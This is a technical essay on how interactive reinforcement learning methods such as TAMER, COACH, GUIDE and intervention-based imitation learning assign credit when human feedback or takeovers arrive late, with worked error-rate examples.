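Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), avoided most of this ambiguity by slowing the robot down. They taught a wheeled robot called Nexi to approach, avoid or keep its distance from an object that the trainer moved around the room. Moving forward and staying still each lasted 1.5 seconds, and turning lasted 2.5. They assumed a feedback delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so a key press between 0.8 and 1.7 seconds after the start of a 1.5-second action would give that action all of the credit. A press half a second after the start would still split the credit equally between that action and the one before it.

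They chose these durations because the robot itself added a further delay. After the program selected a new action, Nexi took some time to visibly change its movement, so the trainer could be judging the old action while the program had already begun the new one. To reduce such errors early in training, the program repeated the previous action whenever several actions had the same predicted feedback. Sessions failed most often because the cameras lost sight of the object without the trainer realising. This problem, which was unrelated to reaction time, continued until the researchers added an audible alarm.

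Nexi eventually learned five behaviours, all taught by Knox. Learning to go to the object took about 27 minutes of active training. The longer actions also made the robot clumsy. At its top speed of 0.075 metres per second, it moved about 11 centimetres before it could choose another action, which is acceptable for approaching an object in a laboratory but not for catching one.

Peng and colleagues trained a virtual dog that moved through coloured rooms, slowing down when it was unsure which action was best and speeding up when it was confident. In a study with 60 participants, it received more explicit feedback where it was uncertain and did better than fixed-speed agents on several measures. In preliminary tests, the researchers tried fixed speeds of 0.5 to 2 seconds per step. Steps that slow don't dilute feedback much, so the benefit probably came from giving people time to think and respond.

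### The 2009 experiments

Knox and Stone's first results were in Tetris, which learning programs struggled with at the time. Nine people trained agents, and in the third run, after two for practice, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. A competing method that also learned from experience with a model of the game's value cleared about 5 lines by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agent any further.

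Each action in Tetris took more than a second, so these results don't show how well TAMER divides credit. The relevant test is Mountain Car, in which 19 people each trained three agents for 20 attempts, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the results with Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning method that learned from the task's own score, which penalised every step before reaching the top. They tuned one version to do well over the first 3 attempts and another over 20.

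On average, the human-trained agents consistently did better than the version of Sarsa tuned for 3 attempts. They also beat the version tuned for 20 attempts during the first five attempts, and the two were about equal after that. Over all twenty attempts, the human-trained agents took fewer steps than either version. Agents with the five best trainers beat both versions throughout, while agents with the five worst ended up somewhat behind the version tuned for 20. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

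The Mountain Car results show that people can train an agent whose individual actions are too fast for them to label. They don't show how much the credit rule contributed, because Knox and Stone did not train a version that gave all the credit to the latest action. A car that repeats the same push for many steps might have learned reasonably well with either rule.

### Deep TAMER's four-second window

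The original TAMER needed hand-designed features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network that learned from the pixels of a video game. It also assumed a much wider range of delays, distributed uniformly from 0.2 to 4 seconds.

The test used the Atari game Bowling, running at about 20 frames per second, or 50 milliseconds per step. Each piece of feedback was spread over a 3.8-second window, which covers 76 steps and gives each a credit of about 0.013. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so a typical step fell within the windows of about three pieces of feedback, some of which the trainer must have meant for other actions.

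Deep TAMER also uses the credit differently. Instead of blending the steps, it trains the network on each step separately, and the credit only sets how much that step counts:

loss = c × (ĥ(s, a) − h)².

When the trainer presses "good", Deep TAMER sets the target to +1 for every step in the window, including irrelevant ones, whereas the blended version only requires the combined prediction to match the feedback. Deep TAMER therefore relies on an irrelevant step recurring with different feedback, which pulls the prediction for that step back towards the average. The program stores all past feedback with the steps it might refer to and retrains on samples from this store every 10 steps, so each key press affects training many times. This reuse can speed up learning, but it adds no information about which step the trainer meant.

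Nine people trained agents for 15 minutes each, after a 10-minute practice session. The agents' average score passed the trainers' average after about 7 minutes, and six of the nine agents ended up better than the person who had trained them. The original TAMER, with five trainers, failed to learn the game. Warnell and colleagues attribute that failure to its simple weighted sum, which couldn't handle pixel input, so the comparison tests the network more than the longer window.

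Bowling may also be unusually forgiving of delayed feedback, because a few decisions settle the result. A player positions the character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on the way. A trainer who presses "good" as the ball nears the pins may well be judging a release from several seconds earlier. In a game that required a new decision every half-second, a four-second window would lump together about eight decisions.

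### COACH and feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER and Deep TAMER assume that a given action in a given state deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this by asking people to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. Participants rated every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some saw the dog behave badly, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and others saw it take the best route. In the third round, all of them saw it take the roundabout route.

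People who had watched the bad dog gave the first step of that round an average of +9.8, while those who had already seen the roundabout route gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. On average, people praised the step only when it improved on what they had seen before. Knox and Stone had similarly suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves.

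COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", therefore treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. V is what it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Suppose two actions have Q values of 10 and 6. An agent that chooses each half the time has a V of 8, so the better action's advantage, Q minus V, is +2. Once the agent chooses the better action 90% of the time, V rises to 9.6 and the advantage shrinks to +0.4. This shrinking fits the observation that trainers give less feedback as an agent improves, and it means the agent can safely leave its policy unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback.

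*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes TAMER from COACH by how each uses feedback. TAMER replaces the task's reward with predicted feedback, while COACH uses feedback directly to adjust the policy, without modelling the trainer. In COACH, positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which builds on a method called GUIDE, takes another approach to changing standards by turning the trainer's scores into comparisons between behaviours within a short time window.

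To handle delay, COACH first looks back a fixed number of steps, d. It then uses an eligibility trace, a running record of earlier actions in which older entries gradually fade. With θ for the policy's parameters, π for the probability it gives to an action and ∇π for the direction in which to move θ to raise that probability, the update at step t is

e ← λe + ∇π(sₜ₋d, aₜ₋d) / π(sₜ₋d, aₜ₋d)

θ ← θ + αhe.

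The first line multiplies the old trace e by λ, a number just below 1, and adds the action from d steps ago. Dividing by π gives rarely chosen actions a bigger update to compensate for their rarity. The second line moves the policy along the whole trace, forwards for praise and backwards for criticism.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set d to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, which is close to the shortest delay they expected from a trainer, so the trace had to cover slower responses. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. Once the trace has built up, about 60% of its weight falls on actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds old, the range of delays the researchers considered typical, and the rest falls on older actions.

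Unlike TAMER's credits, the weights in a COACH trace don't add up to 1. The action from six steps ago gets a weight of 1, and with λ at 0.95 the weights of all the actions can total up to 20. Neighbouring actions don't reduce the intended action's weight, but they receive almost as much themselves. COACH is no better than TAMER at picking out a single 33-millisecond action, because the action from six steps ago gets 5% of the total weight, compared with the 5.5% that a fully covered step would get from a uniform window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds.

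The trainer could also give a special reward of +4, which used a second trace with a λ of 0.9999. This trace fades so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier would still have about 70% of its original weight. The trainer used this reward to teach the robot to drive to a cylinder. The robot had already learned to follow a pink ball, so the trainer led it to the cylinder with the ball and then gave a single +4. The feedback was meant to spread over the whole journey, since every part of it deserved credit.

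With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours tested, each in less than two minutes. TAMER, with a uniform window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that combined several skills. It also tended to forget behaviours it had learned. Suppose many rapid key presses had trained it to predict feedback of 5 for staying still near the ball and 3 for driving towards the cylinder. When both objects were present and the robot correctly stayed still, a single "good" worth 1 would lower the first prediction, eventually below 3, and the robot would drive off. The researchers reliably produced this effect on the real robot. COACH avoids it because any praise makes the praised action more likely.

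One of the researchers did all the training, so the experiment doesn't show how well COACH would work with ordinary users. The forgetting also comes from how TAMER interprets the size of the feedback, and would occur even if every key press were matched to the right action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in the game Minecraft and compared it with Deep TAMER, among other methods.

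## What happens when the assumed delay is wrong

TAMER and COACH both rely on an assumption about how late a trainer's feedback arrives. The damage from a wrong assumption depends on how often the agent switches between good and bad behaviour.

### A model with alternating behaviour

Suppose an agent alternates between runs of m good actions and runs of m bad ones. A trainer judges every action correctly, but each judgement arrives k actions late, where k is no larger than m. The first k actions of each run then get labels meant for the previous run, which are all wrong, so the share of wrong labels is k/m.

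If m is 10 and k is 2, 20% of the labels are wrong. If m and k are both 1, every label is reversed, so the program learns the opposite of what the trainer wants.

Good behaviour should get a label of +1, but if k of its m labels are wrongly −1, the average label is 1 − 2k/m. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the average is 0.6, so the program still learns correctly, but from weaker evidence. The average falls to zero when k is half of m, and beyond that point the feedback discourages good behaviour.

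A block lasts m × Δ seconds, so k/m is roughly the response latency L divided by the duration of a block. If L is 0.8 seconds and each stretch of good or bad driving lasts 8 seconds, about 10% of the labels are wrong, whether the car acts ten times a second or a hundred. The same delay causes more errors when behaviour changes faster, and if the driving switches between good and bad every 0.8 seconds, all the labels are wrong.

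The wrong labels all come just after the agent's behavior changes, so the start of a mistake gets praise and the start of a recovery gets blame. If the recovery looks different from ordinary good driving, as when a car steers back from the edge of the road, more feedback with the same delay will repeat the error instead of averaging it out.

A program can compensate by moving each judgement back by an assumed delay of j actions. If the true delay is k, the share of wrong labels is then |k − j|/m, as long as |k − j| is no larger than m. With m at 10 and a true delay of 6, an assumed delay of 4 reduces the share from 60% to 20%. An assumed delay of 8 also gives 20%, because the labels land two actions too early.

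### Undoing a constant delay

If feedback always arrives exactly k actions late and the program knows k, it can keep a list of recent actions and match each judgement to the action it refers to.

The theory behind this uses the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent's task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, distinguish delays in observing the state, in an action taking effect, and in an action's cost arriving. A trainer's key press is like a late cost. The paper shows how to rewrite a delayed task as one without delays but with more states, and gives separate results for constant and random delays. The idea is that a cost can be counted at a later step than the one that caused it, provided it is discounted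 properly.

A program that is still learning also has to match each delayed reward to the action that caused it. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimate of an action's value after each step. In *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026) show that if actions take effect k steps after the agent chooses them, ordinary Q-learning credits the newest choice with the reward from an older one. They fix this by holding each record of a state, an action and the next state for k steps, and learning from it only when its own reward arrives. They prove that this restores the correct credit exactly, using memory that grows in proportion to k.

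The researchers also tested late rewards in a simulated grid where two agents had to reach two targets. One version of the program stopped learning as soon as an attempt ended, so it missed the rewards that had not yet arrived, including the one for reaching the targets, and learned poorly. Performance recovered fully when the program waited for those rewards and matched them to the right actions. A trainer's feedback on the last moments of an attempt also arrives after it ends, so a program that immediately starts the next attempt could lose that feedback or apply it to the wrong attempt.

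Buffering can bias methods such as Sarsa, which assume that the data come from the agent's current policy. By the time the agent learns from a stored action, its policy may have changed. Sintes and colleagues consider this bias negligible when the agent keeps a simple table of values, but significant when it uses a neural network.

Late observations are harder to handle than late feedback. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) explains that an agent that sees the world late has to consider the last state it saw together with every action it has taken since. With four possible actions and a delay of five steps, each observed state can be paired with 4⁵ = 1,024 action sequences. The paper's method merges combinations that imply the same current state. In a fully predictable environment, this leaves no more states than the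 original task had, but in an unpredictable one the merging is only approximate. An agent waiting for a key press avoids this problem if it sees its surroundings without delay.

### Why a random delay is different

Engineers can make a varying network delay constant by holding every message until the longest possible delay has passed. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) describes an agent that converts a random-delay task into a constant-delay one, so existing methods work without changes. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* notes that the usual buffering method requires a known maximum delay and makes every action wait that long, even when most messages arrive quickly.

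One method avoids waiting by having the agent send a table of actions with one row for each possible arrival time. A component at the machine measures the delay when the table arrives and uses the matching row. In simulated walking and running tasks, some with delays recorded on a real Wi-Fi network, the method did better than earlier ones on every benchmark except one, where the difference was within the normal variation between runs.

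The measurement is possible because each table includes the time of the observation it responds to. For a key press, the program records only when the trainer pressed the key, not when the trainer saw the behaviour that prompted it. The program therefore can't hold every judgement until it is four seconds old, because it can't determine how old each one is when it arrives.

If a trainer's feedback is one action late half the time and three actions late the other half, moving it back by one, two or three actions gives the same average error of one action. With blocks of ten actions, 10% of the labels therefore stay wrong whichever shift the program uses. TAMER's credit rule instead divides the feedback between the candidate actions, but it still doesn't identify which action any single press was about.

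People also take longer to respond to behaviour that is hard to judge, so a delay distribution that fits the easy cases will assign feedback on the hard ones to the wrong actions.

### Ignoring the delay in DQN-TAMER

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when a program ignores the delay. They used a simulated observer instead of a person so that they could set the delay. An agent had to reach a goal in an 8-by-8 maze, starting five steps away. The observer gave +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. Feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The observer also skipped some steps, and in some runs it stopped giving feedback after 30 attempts.

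The researchers compared four programs:

- DQN, short for "deep Q-network", learned only from the maze's own score, which rewarded reaching the goal and slightly penalised every step.
- DQN with reward shaping added the observer's feedback directly to that score, as if there were no delay.
- Deep TAMER learned only from the feedback.
- DQN-TAMER trained one network on the score and another on the feedback, then chose the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions. The weight on the feedback faded over time.

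When feedback was immediate, DQN with reward shaping did better than plain DQN. With the delay, the two did about equally well. Arakawa and colleagues write that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, but in this comparison it only removed the benefit.

The average delay was just 0.8 steps. In the alternating model, the same delays would produce these shares of wrong labels:

| Actions per block | Delay ignored | Feedback moved back one step |
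|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |
| 8 | 10% | 5% |

An untrained agent wandering through a maze probably switches between good and bad steps every few moves, so even a delay of one step can matter.

DQN-TAMER treated feedback delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely, although a delay of one step was six times as common as a delay of two. It still did better than the other programs. This shows some tolerance for a distribution with the wrong shape, but the assumed range was correct, and the researchers tried no other distribution. DQN-TAMER could also learn from the maze's score when the feedback was misleading. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* adds that feedback based on distance to the goal may not resemble feedback from people, who tend to praise too much and change their standards.

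Assuming too short a range of delays can do much more damage. The same survey reports that Deep TAMER, trained by people to play Bowling, worked well with a uniform window reaching back four seconds but far worse with a gamma distribution whose mean was 0.56 seconds. Only about 0.6% of that gamma distribution lies beyond two seconds, so if a trainer judged a release as the ball neared the pins, the release would have received almost no credit.

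Arakawa and colleagues also trained a small robot car, using a camera and software to read the trainer's facial expressions. The software confused positive and negative feedback about 15% of the time, but the car still learned its maze. A delay of 15% of a block would produce the same share of wrong labels. But misread expressions may occur at any time, while errors from delay cluster just after the behaviour changes, so an agent that tolerates one kind of error may not tolerate the other.

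### One fixed delay for fifty trainers

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) tested a fixed delay with 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the learning programs beforehand. These trainers rated the agent by moving a mouse pointer over a window instead of pressing keys, which gave the program a continuous score at every step. The program added this score to the game's own reward. It also trained a model to imitate the trainer's scores. After ten minutes, this model replaced the trainer and guided the agent for ten more.

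The program moved every score back by two seconds in Bowling and by one second in the two navigation games, in which the agent searched a maze for treasure or chased an opponent in hide-and-seek. The researchers chose these delays by trying the games themselves and used them for all 50 trainers.

A continuous score may tolerate this simplification better than a single key press because the trainer's opinion usually changes gradually. If good and bad stretches last five seconds each and a trainer takes 1.5 seconds to respond instead of the assumed 1 second, 10% of the labels in the alternating model would be wrong. But people who rate emotions continuously can lag by one to six seconds, so some trainers may have been much further off. A pointer also keeps giving the same score while the trainer looks away.

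In Bowling, GUIDE did about as well as Deep TAMER, which the researchers had updated to handle continuous actions. In the navigation games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher, averaged over all 50 trainers. GUIDE also did better than the same reinforcement learning method without human feedback.

This comparison doesn't show that a fixed delay is better than a window of possible delays. Both systems learned from the trainer, but GUIDE also learned from the game's reward. In addition, Deep TAMER's window in the navigation games covered only delays of 0.2 to 1 second. If one second was a typical delay, much of the feedback would have arrived too late for that window, unless people were quicker with Deep TAMER's buttons than with GUIDE's pointer.

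Before training their agents, the participants took six short cognitive tests, including a reflex test in which they clicked when the screen changed from yellow to green. People with faster reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a fast-changing game, feedback matches the agent's behaviour more accurately when people respond quickly.

That explanation is plausible, but with an assumed delay fixed at one second, a trainer's feedback is most accurate when it comes exactly one second after the event. Faster feedback would be assigned to behaviour from before the event. Small differences in reflexes would also have little direct effect. If two trainers' reaction times differed by 0.1 seconds and each stretch of behaviour lasted three seconds, their shares of wrong labels would differ by only about three percentage points. Quick reflexes may partly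 reflect better attention or faster judgement. Two tests of spatial reasoning were the best predictors of a trainer's results across all the games.

### Comparing recorded clips

One way to avoid the problem is to ask for the judgement later. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes a method, introduced by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, in which a person watches two short recordings of the agent and chooses the better one. Each choice is linked to a specific pair of recordings, so it doesn't matter whether the person takes two seconds or two minutes to answer.

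From many such choices, the program learns to predict a reward for each action. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the model's probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, this gives about 73%. If people choose the second clip more often than the model predicts, the program raises the predicted rewards for the actions in that clip and lowers them for the actions in the other. An ordinary reinforcement learning program then trains the agent on the predicted rewards.

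The person's choice applies to a whole clip, so the program still has to work out which of its actions in the clip mattered. But this uncertainty depends on the clip's length, which the researchers control, and not on the person's response time.

With this method, people can't correct the agent while it is acting. It can also require many labels. Training on Atari games involved about 5,500 comparisons, according to the survey, which would take more than 15 hours at ten seconds each. The main limit is then how much people can review. In tests on games and simulated robots, agents trained this way didn't always perform as well as agents that learned from the task's own reward.

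### Turning live scores into preferences

*Pref-GUIDE* tries to get preferences without asking people to compare anything. It divides the scores recorded in the GUIDE experiment into windows of ten, each covering five seconds. It then compares all 45 pairs of scores within each window, treating a difference of less than 5% of the full scale as a tie. Finally, it trains a reward model with the same formula as the clip method and uses it to guide the agent after the trainer has left.

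Comparing only scores that are close together in time removes most of the drift in trainers' standards, but it doesn't correct a delay that affects all the scores.

Suppose a window contains five good moments followed by five bad ones, the moments just before it were also bad, and the scores are still two moments late after any correction. Of the 25 comparisons between a good moment and a bad one, 9 are correct, 4 are reversed and 12 are ties. The program would also find false differences between moments that were equally good or equally bad.

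With the 15 trainers who had done best on the cognitive tests, agents trained on these preferences outperformed GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, the agents did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game. Another version trained a separate reward model for each person and combined the 50 models' predictions by vote for each comparison. It gave the best results overall and beat expert-designed rewards in the navigation games. Voting can cancel out individual differences in delay, but if most trainers respond later than the program assumes, most of the models will share the error.

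The method requires no extra work from the trainers, but any timing errors in the scores carry over to the preferences derived from them. The method also needs a period of live feedback before it can start, and the voting version needs a group of trainers.

### Reading brain signals

Researchers have also tried to shorten the delay by detecting a person's reaction before they press anything. When someone sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* reports a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event, followed by a positive peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Using this signal removes the delay and variation that come from choosing a button and moving a hand. But an agent that acts every 150 milliseconds would still begin up to three further actions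 before the positive peak.

The drawback is that software often misclassifies these signals. The survey reports an accuracy of 67% in an experiment by Luo and colleagues and 73% in one by Xu and colleagues. At 67% accuracy, a third of the labels are wrong, the same share as when a perfectly accurate trainer's feedback is late by a third of a block. In a robot navigation task studied by Akinola and colleagues, brain signals generally helped when accuracy was above 65% but gave mixed results below that.

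Luo and colleagues combined brain signals with clip comparison. Participants watched two clips and silently decided which was better, and then the computer picked one at random. An error signal in a participant's brain meant that the computer had picked the clip they thought was worse. The signal referred to the computer's choice, which appeared at a known time. Agents trained this way learned slightly less well than agents trained with button presses.

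Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used brain signals to train a simulated robot arm to move an object around four obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with 54% with a detailed hand-designed reward and none with only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions.

However, Kim and colleagues tested this arm with replayed brain recordings, not with people watching it. The recordings came from 12 people who had watched a robot in an earlier experiment, and were cut into two-second segments that lined up with known events. The program therefore never had to identify which movement a signal referred to. With a live robot that moves continuously, it would also have to detect when each mistake began.

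Brain signals also can't appear before the person recognises the mistake. Someone watching a robot arm hit a bottle may recognise the mistake almost at once, but someone judging a command has to read it first, and a brain sensor wouldn't speed up the reading.

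## Learning from interventions that come late

Taking over the controls gives a learning program more information than pressing a key, because the person shows it what to do. The program can copy the correction without working out which earlier action the person objected to. But it gets examples only from situations where the person was in control, and if the person takes over late, most of those are situations the machine should have avoided.

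### Letting the person decide when to take over

Imitation learning trains a policy on examples of expert behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns from recordings to predict what the expert would do in each state. When the trained policy makes a small error, it reaches a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another error, and the errors build up.

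In an older method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learning policy acts while an expert records what they would have done in each state it reaches. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people who supply actions without being fully in control are likely to give worse examples, partly because the controls seem to lag. For example, a driver who turns the wheel and sees no immediate effect will probably turn it too far.

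In their alternative, HG-DAgger, the "HG" stands for "human-gated", meaning that the person decides when control changes hands. The program repeats four steps:

1. The current policy drives while the person watches.
2. The person takes over when they see fit, brings the car back to safety and returns control.
3. The program adds the person's actions, and the states in which they took them, to its data.
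4. It retrains the policy on all the data collected so far.

In simulated and real driving, HG-DAgger did better than both DAgger and behavioural cloning.

HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for judging which states are safe. It measures how uncertain the policy is about its actions and sets the threshold at the average uncertainty just before people took over (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020, *Fighting Failures with FIRE*). Uncertainty probably rises as the car gets further into unfamiliar states. Late takeovers would then set the threshold too high, and the program would treat some dangerous states as safe.

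### What a late takeover teaches

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid hitting trees but may not learn to stay on the path.

Suppose a program driving a car lets it drift 5 centimetres further from the centre of its lane with each action. The person takes over after 20 actions, when the car is a metre off, and steers it back. The car passes the half-metre mark on the way back, but it is then heading towards the centre, so the program has no example of what to do when the car is half a metre out and still drifting outwards. After retraining, the program may let the car drift out to a metre, copy the person's correction to return it to the centre, and then let it drift again.

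Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism of HG-DAgger in *Learning from Interventions*. They argue that HG-DAgger learns how to recover but ignores the evidence that the person was content while the car was near the middle of the road and objected when it reached the edge.

A policy can learn less from late interventions than from prompt ones, although late ones could conceivably teach it to get out of worse trouble. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger to control Humanoid, a simulated human body that has to walk without falling, on three equally large sets of expert data that differed in how late the interventions came. The policy earned an average reward of 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. The number of attempts that ended early roughly tripled between the low-delay and high-delay sets. Since the sets were the same size, the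 policy did worse because the late corrections were worse examples, not because there were fewer of them.

The body is too hard for people to control, so a program triggered interventions by comparing each action with the one an expert policy would choose. The test therefore measures how much delay harms learning, but not how late people would intervene.

### Using the moments before the takeover

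A program can also learn from the pre-intervention window, the stretch of behaviour just before the person took over, which presumably contains the mistake. Spencer and colleagues call their version of this Expert Intervention Learning. It sorts the data into three groups, which can overlap:

- Actions the policy took well before the takeover are "good enough", because the person let them pass.
- The last part of the policy's drive is "bad". The first part of the person's drive can also count as bad, because the car is still in a state it should have avoided.
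- All the person's actions during the takeover are corrections to copy.

The program learns a cost for every action in every state, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. Good-enough actions should cost no more than zero and bad ones should cost more than zero. If Q is the predicted cost, the training penalty is

max(0, Q) for a good-enough action

max(0, −Q) for a bad one.

A good-enough action with a predicted cost of 0.4 therefore adds a penalty of 0.4, which training reduces by lowering the cost. Once the cost is below zero, the penalty disappears. The program doesn't rank acceptable actions, since the person only wanted driving that was good enough. A third penalty applies whenever the person's own action doesn't have the lowest cost. In driving tests, a program trained this way learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred examples, or about one minute of expert control.

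The method assumes the person takes over as soon as the car leaves the good-enough region. If they wait longer than the window, the program labels the original mistake "good enough" and learns to repeat it.

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a robot arm carries out assembly and packing tasks while an operator watches and takes over when necessary. The operator took about 2 seconds on average to respond to unwanted behaviour, and the robot performed about 15 actions in that time. Sirius therefore treats the 15 actions before each takeover as a separate class and gives them zero weight in training.

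The weight of each class is the share of training it should have, divided by its share of the recorded data. Liu and colleagues raised interventions to half of the total and left the original demonstrations at their recorded share. With an invented set of recorded shares, the weights are:

| Class of data | Recorded share | Training share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
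| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 15 actions before each takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

The 50% share for interventions comes from an earlier method, described in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). The method uses this share because people tend to take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as fitting a part into a hole, and return control once the robot is through. Interventions are therefore concentrated where the task is hardest. The method puts everything else, including the moments before a takeover, in a single class.

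Sirius outperformed it on all four tasks. When Liu and colleagues treated the 15 actions as ordinary robot behaviour instead of discarding them, performance fell on both simulated tasks, so discarding them did help. However, each task had only one operator, and another person might have needed a longer or shorter window.

The operator and the robot together completed every task, so interventions that came two seconds late still prevented failure. The delay affected only what the robot learned afterwards.

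### How long the window should be

The program marks every action in a window before the takeover as bad. A short window misses the mistake when the person responds slowly, while a long one includes many sound actions. For example, if the mistake is a single action, equally likely to be any of the last 30 before the takeover, a 10-action window misses it two-thirds of the time. A 30-action window always includes it but also marks 29 sound actions as bad.

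| Window length | Chance that it contains the mistake | Average number of sound actions marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| 5 actions | 17% | 4.8 |
| 15 actions | 50% | 14.5 |
| 30 actions | 100% | 29 |

The harm from choosing the wrong window length depends on how the program uses the actions in the window. Sirius only discards them, so a window that is too long wastes some good data. Expert Intervention Learning teaches the policy to avoid them, so a window that is too long can make it avoid sound behaviour, especially attempts to recover from a mistake, as with late key presses. A window that is too short harms both methods. Sirius, for example, then trains the robot to copy the mistake.

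Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Expert Intervention Learning on driving data with late takeovers. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking everything outside the window as good. They then labelled states as good only if they came more than 30 steps before a takeover. Even so, the resulting policy drove faster than those from all the other methods and did not finish any attempt on a simulated highway. They attribute this to a cost function that was too optimistic, because late takeovers had left many unsafe states labelled as good.

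Another way to use the run-up is to move the correction earlier. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a cruise control system that learns the speed a driver prefers at each place on a familiar route. When a driver presses a pedal, the system extends the recorded intervention backwards along the road by half its length. At a steady speed, four seconds on the accelerator would make the car start speeding up two seconds earlier on the next drive. The extension is capped at three seconds so that a long intervention doesn't change the planned speed for too much of the road before it. The system also averages the result with the car's existing speed plan, because people tend to overcorrect.

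In a driving simulator, 43 people intervened for an average of 54.68% of the time when using the original system and 22.97% when using the learning one. But everyone used the original system first, and the study didn't test a learning version without the backward shift, so it doesn't show how much the shift helped. The length of an intervention is also a rough guide to how late it came, so someone who reacts very late but presses the pedal only briefly gets a small adjustment. The system learned from accidental interventions too, which drivers found hard to undo.

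### Asking how late the takeover was

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions, asks the person afterwards how serious the situation had become.

It assumes that the person keeps a rough mental total of the errors in the last w steps and takes over when this total exceeds a threshold, α:

c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … + c(s_w, a_w) > α,

where c is the cost the person attaches to each action. With a steady error costing 0.2 per step, a strict supervisor with a threshold of 1 takes over after 6 steps, while a relaxed or distracted one with a threshold of 3 takes over after 16. A single error costing more than 3 makes both of them respond at once.

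The program doesn't know these costs, so it has to infer them. After a takeover, the person gives it one of four labels:

1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within 10 steps.
3. It was about to fail unless someone took over immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the person took over too late to save it.

These labels measure accumulated error rather than elapsed time, so someone who responds to a skid in half a second might give the same label as someone who lets a slow drift continue for ten seconds. Zhu and colleagues chose coarse labels because people are poor at estimating exact numbers. People can also give the labels after all the driving is finished, so labelling doesn't require quick reactions.

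The program then compares pairs of segments, one that led to a takeover and one that didn't. Suppose a takeover has a label of 2, which means the total error before it exceeded 2. If a second segment passed without a takeover while the threshold was 1, its total error was at most 1, so the first segment must have contained more error. If the threshold during the second segment had been 3, that segment could have contained more error than the first, so the program wouldn't compare them.

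The program learns a penalty for each action from many such comparisons, using the same formula as the method for comparing recorded clips. A 30-step segment before a takeover might contain 20 steps of steady driving and 10 of drifting. Steady driving is also common in quiet segments, so only a high penalty for drifting can account for the difference. The program can therefore use a long window without penalizing every action in it.

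Comparisons alone don't define the costs precisely enough, so the method also adds random changes to the expert's recorded actions and trains the program to predict a cost equal to the size of each change. Finally, it trains a policy to copy the expert where expert data exist and to choose low-cost actions everywhere else, including in the period before a takeover.

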